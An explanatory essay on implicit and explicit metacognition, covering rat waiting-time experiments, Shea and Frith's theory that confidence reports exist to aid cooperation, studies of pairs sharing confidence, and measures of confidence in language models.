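# Implicit and Explicit Metacognition, and What Confidence Reports Are For

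## What are implicit and explicit metacognition, and how is confidence measured?

A rat will usually wait longer for its reward after an easy choice than after a hard one, and a person who has made an easy choice can say "I'm fairly sure". Psychologists treat both as metacognition, which is the monitoring or control of a cognitive process using information about that process. John Flavell named the subject in the 1970s, and researchers have since looked for metacognition in adults, infants, monkeys, pigeons and rats, and lately in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike the rat's wait, the person's statement can change what a listener does, and much of the argument about metacognition in people and machines is over how much this effect on listeners matters.

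The rat result comes from *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014). The experimenters trained ten rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go to a left or right port, depending on which odour was stronger. A correct choice earned a drop of water after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. A wrong choice earned nothing, and no signal marked it as wrong, so the rat eventually had to give up and start a new trial. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials, to measure how long a rat would wait when it was right.

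The longer a rat waited, the more likely it was to have chosen correctly, from chance level at the shortest waits to nearly perfect at the longest. Rats waited longer on easier mixtures after correct choices, but gave up sooner on them after errors. Lak and colleagues explain this by modelling confidence as the distance between the rat's noisy reading of the odour and the dividing line between "left" and "right". When the mixture is easy, only a large burst of noise can push the reading over the line, and it usually ends up just barely across, so confidence is low. A rat that had only learned which odours are usually rewarded would wait equally long after correct and incorrect choices.

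The model also gives an ideal waiting time. Let C be the rat's confidence, τ the time constant of the reward delays (1.5 seconds here) and κ the average rate of reward the rat could earn by moving on. The rat should leave once the reward it expects per second from staying drops to κ, which happens at

WT = τ · ln [ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

If κτ is 0.2, a rat with 60% confidence should wait about 2.7 seconds and a rat with 90% confidence about 5.4. The rats' actual waits fitted the model closely.

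A later experiment with pictures instead of smells fits less well. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues (2019), in *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, found that rats waited about 4.7 seconds longer after correct choices than after wrong ones, but clearer pictures lengthened the waits after both. Perhaps in some of those errors the rat saw the picture clearly but applied the wrong rule to it. Either way, waiting time is a good but imperfect measure of confidence.

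### Monitoring, control and awareness

Monitoring gathers information about a cognitive process, and control changes the process in response. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, gives the example of a word on the tip of the tongue. Feeling that one knows the word is monitoring, and running through the alphabet to try each first letter is control. In the rat, estimating how likely the choice was to be right is monitoring, and deciding whether to stay or leave is control.

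Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, reserve the word "metacognition" for control that uses a representation of a property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability. An animal that goes for the larger of two rewards is not using metacognition in this sense, because it is guided by the value of things in the world. Their example of metacognition involves a group of neurons in the visual cortex whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The spread of firing rates across the group indicates how reliable that estimate is. If the brain uses the spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, Shea and colleagues count this as metacognition, even if none of the process is conscious. Others use the word only when a mind represents its own mental states as mental states.

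Implicit metacognition runs automatically and need not be conscious or reportable. Explicit metacognition is conscious and reportable, as in "I'm sure". Frith describes an experiment on skilled typists in which the two disagreed. The experimenters secretly corrected some of the typists' errors on the screen and inserted errors that the typists had not made. The typists slowed down after their real errors, including the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many of them reported the inserted errors as their own and were unaware of the corrected ones.

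Shea and colleagues describe this distinction using dual-process psychology, which divides thinking into a fast "system 1" and a slow "system 2". System 1 processes run in parallel and are hardly affected when working memory is busy. System 2 handles problems one at a time, depends on working memory, and works better in people who score higher on tests of general intelligence. Its contents are typically conscious. Implicit metacognition is system 1 metacognition, and explicit metacognition is system 2 metacognition. Shea and colleagues say that their proposal would still hold under other theories of higher-level control.

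Under this scheme, the rat's waiting counts as implicit. Shea and colleagues accept that experiments on rats, monkeys and pigeons show behaviour that follows internal signals, not just external cues. But they argue that a strong internal signal could trigger reward-seeking automatically, without the animal working out what the signal means.

### Behaviour, report and internal signal

Researchers have three ways to get at confidence: they can watch what a subject does, ask the subject, or look inside.

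Three common behavioural measures of confidence are waiting, betting on a decision already made, and opting out. Betting assumes that people and animals bet more when they are more confident. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes a study of opting out in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on some trials could take a "sure bet", a smaller but certain reward, instead of judging. Lak and colleagues distrust this design because a monkey might take the sure bet when its attention has lapsed, and because no trial yields both a judgement and an opt-out. Waiting and betting avoid the problem because they come after the choice.

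Asking people how confident they are is simpler, but they must be able to talk or use a scale. They rate their confidence in an answer they have given, or predict whether they will remember something later. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung note in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Metacognition* that patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex can be poor at predicting their memory but normal at judging it afterwards, so it matters which judgment an experimenter asks for.

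Neuroscientists study the internal signals of confidence. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues recorded from single neurons in this region at the front of the rat brain. The activity of some neurons tracked confidence whether the rat had judged a smell or a sound. Lak and colleagues had earlier used a drug to silence the region in four rats. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited as long for a reward on average, but the length of a wait became a much weaker predictor of whether the choice was right. At least in these rats, making a decision and acting on confidence in it depend on partly separate brain mechanisms.

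All three measures have a counterpart in a language model. Such a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, collected all three from the same models on 1,000 factual questions with four options each:

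- **Abstention**, or declining to answer, is the behavioural measure. When the researchers added a fifth option for "no clearly correct answer", OpenAI's GPT-4o took it 56.6% of the time, although every question had a right answer on the list.
- **Stated confidence**, which machine-learning papers call verbal or verbalized confidence, is the report. The researchers showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten labels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
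- **Token-probability confidence** is the internal signal: the probability the model gave to the option it chose. Raw probabilities are often too extreme, so the researchers first softened them by a constant that they had fitted on separate questions.

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, liken token probabilities to the rat's waiting because neither is a report. The comparison is loose, since the rat acts and gives up time by waiting, whereas a researcher reads the token probability off the model, much as a physiologist reads a neuron. Abstention is closer to the rat's waiting, and Kumaran (2026) tests it in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. The model answers and rates its confidence, and only later learns that it may either commit the answer to a user or say "I don't know".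 Every trial therefore yields an answer, a rating and a decision, which the monkeys' sure bet could not provide.

Researchers can look further inside a model by studying its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier, in effect a weighted sum of those numbers, trained to predict something such as whether the model's answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can use activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues made such a direction by averaging a model's activations over 25 high-confidence trials and subtracting the average over 25 low-confidence ones.

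### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores from any source can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. An example shows how much they can differ. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each answer 100 questions and each get 60 right.

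| Speaker | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 80% on 50 answers, of which 40 are right; 40% on the other 50, of which 20 are right | 0 | 0.71 |
| Cleo | 90% on every right answer, 80% on every wrong one | 0.38 | 1 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence, with each group weighted by its size. Cleo's 60 right answers have a gap of 0.1 and her 40 wrong ones a gap of 0.8, which averages to 0.38. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly picked right answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

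Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify her mistakes. Although Cleo, a hypothetical person invented by Fleming and Lau, is badly overconfident, she is never more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one.

Language models can move towards Ada's position. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised miscalibrated confidence. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted its ratings among a few values it used often until the average was right. In Kumaran's tests of four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, stated confidence on the ten-label scale had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token-probability confidence. Steyvers and Peters report that studies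 consistently find a gap in this direction.

AUROC scores should be compared with care because they depend on how hard the task is. Someone who guesses every answer is right only by luck, and can't use self-knowledge to tell the lucky guesses from the others. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend also measuring metacognitive efficiency, which compares a person's discrimination with the best possible at that level of performance.

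Control within one agent needs only good discrimination and a suitable threshold, while communication also needs a scale that speaker and listener share. If Cleo privately withheld every answer she rates below 85%, she would never give a wrong answer again. Her terrible calibration wouldn't matter, because she only has to know her own scale. But a listener who takes her "80%" at face value will believe 40 false things. Ada's listener has the shared scale but still cannot tell which of her answers to doubt.

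The rats and the typists controlled their behavior without reporting anything. If implicit monitoring already works without an explicit report, what is the report for? Shea and colleagues call this a "pressing puzzle" and propose that explicit metacognition exists so that people can share it, though the puzzle does not depend on their answer.

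## What do Shea, Frith and colleagues say explicit metacognition is for?

Shea, Frith and colleagues say that explicit metacognition helps people work together. When someone tells a partner "I'm fairly sure", the partner can give that opinion more weight, and the two may decide better than if each had kept their confidence private. Shea and colleagues call this supra-personal control, because it guides thinking that involves more than one person. In their view, implicit metacognition is for intrapersonal control, which guides thinking within one person.

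The neuroscientist Chris Frith proposed an early version of the idea in 2012, and he and five colleagues developed it into a full theory two years later. In *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020), four of the six and Stephen Fleming argue that people learn explicit metacognition from one another, much as they learn to read.

### Frith's first version

Frith builds on the finding that people are surprisingly bad at explaining their own behaviour. In one experiment he describes, people chose between two jams, then tasted their choice again and explained it. Sometimes the experimenters secretly gave them the jam they had rejected. More than half the time, people missed the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

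Explicit metacognition seems unlikely to help people control their own minds if it gives such a poor picture of how the mind works. Frith thinks it helps them because when someone gives reasons, even wrong ones, others can discuss and correct them. He calls the improvement of social interaction "the major, if not the only, function" of explicit metacognition.

The claim that explicit metacognition helps people coordinate needs some defence, because people also coordinate without thinking about it. Frith's example is a task in which people press a left button for red and a right button for green. The coloured signal also points left or right, and people are slower when it points away from the correct button. The slowing disappears if they only have to respond to red and can ignore green. It comes back when a second person sits beside them and responds to green. So people automatically keep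 track of their partner's half of the task, even though this makes them slower at their own.

Frith suggests that explicit metacognition also makes discussion possible, in which people compare what they saw and how sure they were. He acknowledges that honeybees also pool information, by dancing, when a swarm chooses a new nest, but they can use their dance for only a few fixed problems and presumably dance automatically. People can invent a vocabulary for a new problem. In an experiment on faint visual signals, each pair of partners worked out its own scale of confidence, and one pair's ran from "saw it well" to "only saw a blank".

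### The argument from access

The 2014 theory depends much less on the failures of introspection. Its main argument is about which signals a learning process can reach, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Metacognition, in the narrow sense, controls a cognitive process by means of signals about it, such as how reliable it is.
2. This happens constantly without awareness, in people and in many other animals.
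3. Inside one head, ordinary learning can discover how best to use these signals, because it has access to them.
4. One person's learning processes have no access to the signals in another person's head.
5. People who act together usually do better if they can allow for how reliable each person's perception or memory is.
6. So some of these signals have to get from one head to another, and explicit metacognition exists to select them and make them public.

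The narrow definition at the start keeps metacognition from including every process that controls another. Under the broad definition, "cognition about cognition", nobody would need experiments to find it in animals. The narrow definition does cover someone whose brain registers that two incompatible actions are both under way, and who slows down to settle the conflict. Shea and colleagues still find plenty of metacognition outside awareness. Besides the typists, they mention a patient who adapted her behaviour to the difficulty of a task although she never felt any mental effort.

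A small example shows why access is the heart of the argument. Suppose a person looks at a stick and also feels it. Sight suggests a length of 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and touch suggests 12 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The best estimate weights each sense by one over its variance:

L = (10/1² + 12/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 10.4 cm

Frith notes that the brain combines the senses in about this way, giving more weight to the less noisy one, and that nobody has to be aware of it. Suppose instead that one person looks at the stick while another feels it. If they tell each other only "10" and "12", they might as well settle on 11. To do better, they also have to convey how sure they are, with the one looking saying something like "I'm pretty sure" and the one feeling something like "that's a rough guess".

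The most doubtful claim is that ordinary learning can replace explicit metacognition when a person works alone. Learning from experience takes repetition and some sign of success or failure. A person alone with an unfamiliar problem has had no chance to learn how much to trust a feeling of doubt about it, and might well gain by stopping to think about that feeling. So the argument makes explicit metacognition look unnecessary for familiar solitary tasks, but not for new ones. Experiments are needed to test whether people do gain from it when they are alone.

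The last step of the argument also has a gap, because confidence can pass between people without anyone selecting it to share. Heyes and colleagues point out that people automatically show confidence in their posture, voice and speed of movement, and that observers automatically read these signs. Shea and colleagues could reply that such signs are crude, and that their theory is mostly about new tasks, for which partners have no habits to rely on.

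### What explicit metacognition does

In this theory, explicit metacognition has three functions. It puts information about a cognitive process into a form that a person can report. It works out what that information means for action, such as whether to try harder, start again or discount somebody's opinion. When there is no ready-made signal, it builds one from weaker clues.

Whether a signal exists depends on the task. When someone judges which of two patches is brighter, the difference in evidence between the two already indicates how secure the judgement is. Shea and colleagues call this direct access, and they expect reports that rest on it to follow accuracy closely. A student judging how hard a list of words will be to learn has no such signal, since the learning hasn't happened yet, and has to infer an answer from clues such as how easily the words read. Other clues people may use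 are how long they took to answer, how familiar the answer feels, and what other people would probably say.

Inference leaves more room for error. Heyes and colleagues describe a study in which people memorised faces and later tried to pick them out from photographs, half of them brightly lit and half dim. People were less accurate but more confident with the bright photographs, presumably because they mistook the ease of taking in a bright picture for recognition.

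System 2 can handle only a few signals at once, so explicit metacognition often has to work with summaries. Busy people seem to switch from using several clues to using a single overall one. Shea and colleagues suggest that partners in perception experiments exchange such a summary, which reflects both the strength of what they saw and how noisy the impression was. Shea and colleagues did not know whether people could report strength and noise separately.

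Sharing metacognitive information can help with the task at hand, as when team-mates tell each other during a match how confident they are. It can also help over time, through teaching. For example, a child who runs out of animals to name can learn from a teacher to go through farm animals and then pets. The teacher need not understand the underlying process. Similarly, people are badly wrong about what information they use to catch a ball, but they can still usefully tell each other how sure they are.

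Reporting seems to be the only one of these jobs that needs an audience. Someone alone could ask what a feeling of doubt means, or infer doubt from a slow answer. Even a reportable form could be useful in private, because system 2 reasons with conscious contents whether or not anyone is listening. Heyes and colleagues accept this, writing that explicit metacognition passes information to other processes in the same person as well as to other people. They give it both intrapersonal and suprapersonal functions.

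### How strong is the claim?

Saying that explicit metacognition is "for" cooperation can mean several things, and Shea and colleagues are careful to separate them.

The modest claim is that explicit metacognition plays a part in successful coordination between people. Experiments on pairs of people can test this directly. The claim could be true even if explicit metacognition evolved for some other purpose, just as noses are good for holding up glasses but didn't evolve to do so.

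Shea and colleagues also make the bolder claim that the ability to represent metacognitive information in system 2 evolved because it helped people cooperate. On this view, early humans may have had a system 2, and perhaps language, before they could use either to talk about confidence, and private uses of the ability came later as a side effect. Shea and colleagues admit that private uses are probably the most obvious in everyday life, and that they don't have room to assess the evolutionary claim properly.

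They also mention a much more radical possibility, that system 2 itself evolved to select, construct and broadcast metacognitive information. They offer no evidence for it, and the rest of their theory doesn't depend on it.

If pairs decide better when they share confidence, that supports the modest claim but is only weak evidence about evolution. Clear signs of explicit metacognition in a species that cooperates little would be strong evidence against the evolutionary claim. Failing to find such signs in animals would support it only slightly, because animals also lack language and may differ from people in other relevant ways, such as working memory capacity.

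### Is it just mindreading?

An older idea is that metacognition belongs with mindreading (also called mentalizing), the ability to work out what other people see, want or believe. In Shea and colleagues' deliberately crude contrast, metacognition on the mindreading account lets one hunter infer that another has seen a rabbit, while on their account it lets the hunter who has seen the rabbit inform the other how well he can tell where it is. Their account starts with a person's own processes, and communication is essential to it.

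In *Sharing the World*, Frith (2025) summarises a rival proposal by the philosopher Peter Carruthers that reflective consciousness emerged when people turned their ability to read other minds on themselves. Some evidence links mindreading to metacognition. In experiments in *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, people judged how confident they were in their answers while doing a second task. Their confidence became less accurate when the second task involved mindreading, but not when it was a similar task without mindreading.

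Other evidence suggests that metacognition and mindreading are separate abilities. *Metacognition and mindreading in young children* tested four-year-olds in Japan and Germany. The Japanese children did worse at mindreading, but both groups did equally well at metacognition, and the two abilities were not correlated in either group. They may still come to depend on each other as children get older.

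The two theories are less opposed than the rabbit example suggests, because Carruthers is proposing what machinery produces explicit metacognition, while Shea and colleagues are proposing what it is for. People could use mindreading machinery to assess their own confidence and do so mainly to tell others. Heyes and colleagues consider a similar possibility, in which an architecture first develops for mindreading and then learns to process signals from inside the thinker, though they say no evidence yet bears on it directly.

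### From function to origin

Shea and colleagues left open whether genes or culture had shaped explicit metacognition. They reasoned that if genes were mainly responsible, it should appear early, without instruction, and in much the same form everywhere. Heyes and colleagues favour culture, although they accept that infants may inherit a core of implicit metacognition. They compare explicit metacognition to reading, a skill the brain did not evolve for. Teachers help children build it out of abilities that evolved for recognising small objects.

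They think people have to learn to tell feelings of confidence apart from other feelings. For example, someone who meets a bear should not mistake fear for uncertainty about whether it is a bear. Even adults can confuse such feelings. When experimenters briefly flashed a disgusted face, people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual judgement shifted a little. Heyes and colleagues suggest that games such as peek-a-boo may help, because the child hears one phrase when the adult's face is visible and another when it is hidden.

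People also have to learn what the feelings mean. They usually judge easy-to-read statements more likely to be true. But after experimenters showed them false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were hard, they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. Finally, people need to learn a shared scale for confidence. People from the same culture generally agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", but not on the probability each word stands for.

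The experiments on ease show that adults can quickly relearn what a feeling means. These adults could already report their confidence, however, so the experiments cannot show how people first acquire that ability. Studies of training come closer to showing this. Feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task improved their calibration in a memory task as well, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to use one rating scale. Metacognitive training in schools has also improved pupils' reading and mathematics.

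Heyes and colleagues are more cautious about a further claim, that cultural selection has made explicit metacognition as useful as it is. On this account, good ways of monitoring one's own mind would have spread because people copied them, whether or not anyone understood why they worked. Heyes and colleagues do give a reason to expect this, which is that a skilled person's partners also benefit from the skill, so skilled people have a motive to teach it.

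They asked for studies of twins and of different cultures, and some now exist. Xiaohong Wan and colleagues studied adult twins, and Benke summarizes their result in the title *Environment Shapes Emotional Cognitive Abilities More Than Genes*. That fits the theory, but "environment" includes much more than learning from other people. The Japanese and German four-year-olds did not differ in metacognition, but students in Beijing have judged their perceptual decisions more efficiently than students in London. If culture explains the difference between the students, its effects may take years to show.

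Shea and colleagues also think that explicit metacognition helps culture to accumulate, as each generation discusses and improves what it learned from the last. This is a larger claim, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Restricted Access to Working Memory Does Not Prevent Cumulative Score Improvement* reports an experiment in which scores kept rising over successive rounds of learning even when people had limited use of their working memory. Explicit metacognition needs working memory, so it probably was not necessary for the improvement, at least on that task.

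### Predictions and what would refute them

Shea and colleagues end with four predictions, the first four in the table. The last comes from Heyes and colleagues.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| On a new joint task, pairs suffer when they cannot talk about how sure they are, in a way that they don't when they cannot talk about the task itself | Pairs do as well without talk of confidence, or lose just as much from either kind of silence |
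| Keeping partners' working memory busy hurts their joint performance by making the confidence they share less accurate or less varied, but hardly affects implicit metacognition | Shared confidence stays as good as before, or implicit metacognition suffers just as much |
| People with higher general intelligence do better on new joint tasks | Intelligence and joint performance are unrelated |
| Animals cannot learn to seek a reward after decisions they are unsure of and to hold back after decisions they are confident in | Animals that have learned to bet on confident decisions master the reversed rule |
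| People who are good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones pass the skill on better to their partners | Partners improve just as much after working with someone who is bad at it |

The prediction about blocked communication is hard to test as it stands. Two people looking for a lost key would surely be hindered more by being unable to say "I've looked in the kitchen" than by being unable to say "I'm 80% sure". The prediction makes more sense for tasks in which both partners see the same thing and already know each other's answers, so confidence is the main thing left to share. Most of the experiments on group decisions use tasks like this.

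There is some support for the prediction about working memory. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) had people make visual judgements and rate their confidence while holding a string of letters in mind and putting it into alphabetical order. Longer strings made both the judgements and the ratings worse. Metacognitive efficiency, which adjusts for how well people did on the visual task, fell only when the letters needed a lot of rearranging. So confidence reports seem to compete with the active use of working memory more than with storage. *Cognitive Control and Metacognition* also concludes from similar results that monitoring and reporting confidence takes up mental resources. But the people in the letter experiment had no partner, so the result fits the view that explicit metacognition is for private control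 as well as it fits the view that it is for communication.

The prediction about intelligence is even weaker. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to do better at most new mental tasks, so researchers would learn little from a correlation unless they showed that the advantage came from better use of shared confidence.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that rhesus monkeys decline memory tests when their memory is poor, and continue to do so when the test changes. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports that four macaques bet time on their answers in a memory task and a perceptual task. All four matched their bets to their accuracy better than chance in both tasks, which the researchers call introspection. Shea and colleagues would reply that a feeling of confidence might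 simply trigger the bet, as they say it might in the rats. Reversing the rule for acting on confidence is meant to settle this, because an animal that understood its own confidence could learn to act on it in the opposite way.

That test may not be as decisive as they hope. They also say that automatic learning can use metacognitive signals like any other cue. If so, an animal might learn the reversed rule by trial and error, without explicit metacognition. How fast the animal learned the rule would then matter more than whether it learned it.

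Developmental psychologists have also used the theory to predict that, if explicit metacognition is mainly for telling others, children should show it first when somebody needs to know. Children under six usually fail a simple test in which they see several toys and the experimenter hides one without showing them which. They claim to know which one it is. Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026), in *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, changed the test so that somebody needed the answer. One experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left the room. Her colleague, who would get a sticker for naming the right animal, then asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?"

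When the children could see the animal through a clear window in the box, they almost never said they didn't know. When the window was blurry, three-year-olds admitted they didn't know on 81% of trials. The blur itself might have reminded the children that they couldn't see, so the researchers sat a new group in front of a solid wall. Those children admitted they didn't know on 63% of trials. In earlier studies without a partner to help, the figures were 22% and 30%.

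The researchers also ran the solid-wall version without the partner, with the experimenter who had hidden the animal asking the question herself. Three-year-olds admitted ignorance on 45% of trials. This was lower than the 63% with the partner, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Much of the improvement on earlier studies must therefore have come from something other than the partner, perhaps the box, which made the difference between seeing and not seeing obvious. Each version had only about 32 children, with two trials per child in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate social advantage.

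## Do people decide better together when they share their confidence?

Two people can make better decisions together than the better of them makes alone, provided they are about equally good at the task and can tell each other how sure they are. The main evidence comes from four experiments in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010). Frith, one of the researchers, later drew on the results for his theory of explicit metacognition. Earlier research had mostly found that groups rarely outperform their best member.

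On each trial, two partners saw two displays one after the other, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display was a ring of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and each partner privately chose the display that contained it. If the partners disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. In three of the experiments, they then learned which display was correct.

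To measure a person's sensitivity, the researchers plotted how often that person chose the second display against the difference in contrast between the displays. The curve is steeper for a more sensitive person. They drew the same curve for each pair's joint answers. A pair does better together than either partner does alone if its curve is steeper than the better partner's.

### What could partners be telling each other?

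Bahrami and colleagues considered four possibilities. Each gives a formula for the highest sensitivity a pair can reach when the partners have sensitivities s1 and s2:

| What the partners share | Pair's sensitivity | Partners at 1 and 0.8 | Partners at 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their answers, and they toss a coin when they disagree | (s1 + s2)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Only their answers, but feedback teaches them whom to follow | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1 | 1 |
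| Their confidence on each trial | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| What each of them saw and, separately, how noisy it was | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The confidence formula follows from a simple model. Let Δ be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch is in the second display. Each partner gets a noisy reading of Δ, where the noise has standard deviation σ. Sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, so we can set s = 1/σ. The partner's confidence depends on z, the reading divided by σ, which is how many standard deviations the reading is from "no difference". The sign of z shows which display the partner favours.

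Suppose the pair adds the two z values and chooses the second display if the sum is positive. The sum is Δ(s1 + s2) on average. Each z has noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing gives the pair's sensitivity:

s_pair = (s1 + s2)/√2

The partners can apply the rule without arithmetic by going with whoever is surer, because the sum of two numbers with opposite signs takes the sign of the one that is larger in absolute value.

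If s1 is the better partner's sensitivity, the pair beats that partner when (s1 + s2)/√2 > s1, which simplifies to

s2 > (√2 − 1) · s1 ≈ 0.41 · s1

The weaker partner must be at least about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one for the pair to do better than the stronger partner alone. Suppose the stronger partner judges a particular contrast difference correctly 84% of the time. A partner with 0.8 times the sensitivity is right 79% of the time, and together they reach 90%. A partner with 0.3 times the sensitivity is right 62% of the time, and together they reach only 82%, which is worse than the stronger partner alone.

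The pair loses because it treats equal confidence as equal evidence. In units of z, both partners have the same amount of noise, but the weaker partner's signal is only 0.3 times as strong, so that partner's high confidence more often comes from noise. The pair could correct for this by giving the weaker partner's confidence less weight, but they would have to know how noisy each of them is, as well as how sure each feels. The last formula in the table assumes that they know this. It weights the evidence as the best estimate of the stick's length does, and under this formula a partner never does harm.

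### What the pairs did

In the basic experiment, the 15 pairs, whose members had similar sensitivity, were significantly more sensitive than their better members. This ruled out both formulas in which partners share only their answers. It could not distinguish between the other two, which give nearly the same result for similar partners (1.27 and 1.28 in the table).

To separate them, Bahrami and colleagues ran a second experiment with 11 pairs, secretly adding noise to the images seen by both partners, only one, or neither, depending on the trial. When both or neither got the noise, pairs again beat their better member. When only one did, pairs did not, and they fell well short of what they could have achieved by sharing both the evidence and its noisiness. In most cases where one partner was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair did worse than the better partner.

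The confidence model also predicts that, across all the cases, the pair's sensitivity divided by the stronger partner's will be 0.71 + 0.71r, where r is the weaker partner's sensitivity divided by the stronger one's. The line that best fitted the data was 0.74 + 0.60r. On that line, a pair does as well as its stronger partner when r is about 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. The fit is impressive for a model with no adjustable parameters, although the 44 data points came from only 11 pairs.

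In the other two experiments, pairs needed to talk to get the benefit, but they didn't need feedback on whether they were right. In one, 14 pairs got feedback but could not talk. When they disagreed, the computer randomly picked one member, who knew both answers, to decide. These pairs did no better than their better members. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but got no feedback. They still beat their better members, and their sensitivity did not differ significantly from the confidence model's prediction.

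Shea and colleagues predicted that pairs on a new task do worse when they cannot say how sure they are. The experiment without talk comes close to testing this, but the silent partners could not say anything else either, such as where in the ring they had seen the odd patch. Bahrami and colleagues inferred, mainly from how well the scores fitted the model, that the talking pairs shared confidence. They admit that partners might instead have shared both the evidence and how noisy it was and then used them badly, though the researchers never heard a pair report the two separately.

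The 41% threshold may not hold for partners who know each other well. The noise affected one partner or the other at random and the partners were not told about it, so they could not learn whose confidence to discount. By contrast, a junior doctor and a consultant already know which of them is more experienced.

### Is it the confidence that helps?

Confidence can help a pair even if the two people never interact. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, replicated the benefit by taking the more confident person's answer to each question, which is the rule the confidence model implies. Psychologists call the habit of trusting confidently expressed information the "confidence heuristic", and *Does interaction matter?* points out that jurors, doctors and investors could all use it.

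The rule fails when confidence is misleading. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, describe further work by Koriat in which partners still relied on each other's confidence in such cases and did worse together than alone. For example, if many people are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a partner who hesitantly suggests Canberra will be overruled.

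Blanchard and colleagues ran their own test with general-knowledge questions instead of faint patches. The 210 Australian students worked in 105 pairs over a video link. Each student answered a question, rated their confidence in the answer, and then answered it again. Before the second answer, the student either had no contact with the partner, saw the partner's answer and confidence rating for five seconds, or discussed the question with the partner until they agreed. The researchers had also measured how confident each student generally was, using separate tests, and formed pairs in which both students were high, both were low, or one was high and one was low. The table gives the average gain in accuracy from the first answer to the second, in percentage points:

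| Pair | No contact | Saw the partner's answer and rating | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low in confidence | 1.4 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| One low, one high | −0.4 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Both high in confidence | −0.4 | 5.9 | 10.4 |

Both kinds of contact helped every type of pair, and pairs with at least one generally confident member gained more from discussion. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that confident people tend to stick to their answers unless they have to defend them.

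This is a weaker test than the one in 2010. It compares pairs with the average of their members, so a pair could gain just because the weaker student copied the stronger one. No group saw the partner's answer without the confidence rating, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from confidence. The tests also had only ten questions for each kind of contact and measured accuracy rather unreliably. Two earlier studies with a similar design found no gain, perhaps because people's confidence did not track their accuracy on those questions.

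The large gain from discussion also suggests that people benefit from sharing more than their confidence. They can give reasons for an answer about history or music, and Blanchard and colleagues mention evidence that good arguments can outweigh confidence. Someone who saw a faint patch for 85 milliseconds has few reasons to give, so their confidence is most of what they can usefully add. The 2010 task therefore probably shows the value of shared confidence most clearly, but overstates how much it contributes to the benefit of ordinary discussions.

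### Finding a common scale

Partners often lack a shared scale of confidence at first, as the studies cited in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* show. *Investigating conversational dynamics* (2015) gives the example of one partner who is "sure" of one option while the second partner "thinks" it could be the other. Because they use different words, it is hard to tell how much surer one is.

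In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) studied how pairs solve this problem when they talk through a perceptual task. Partners readily picked up each other's ways of speaking. Matching each other's speech overall did not help them, but pairs did better the more they converged on the words that mattered for the task. Blanchard and colleagues note that these partners rarely used numbers and preferred phrases such as "I'm absolutely sure" or "that was a wild guess". The link between shared words and performance is a correlation, so shared words may improve decisions, or partners who see similar things may find it easier to agree on words.

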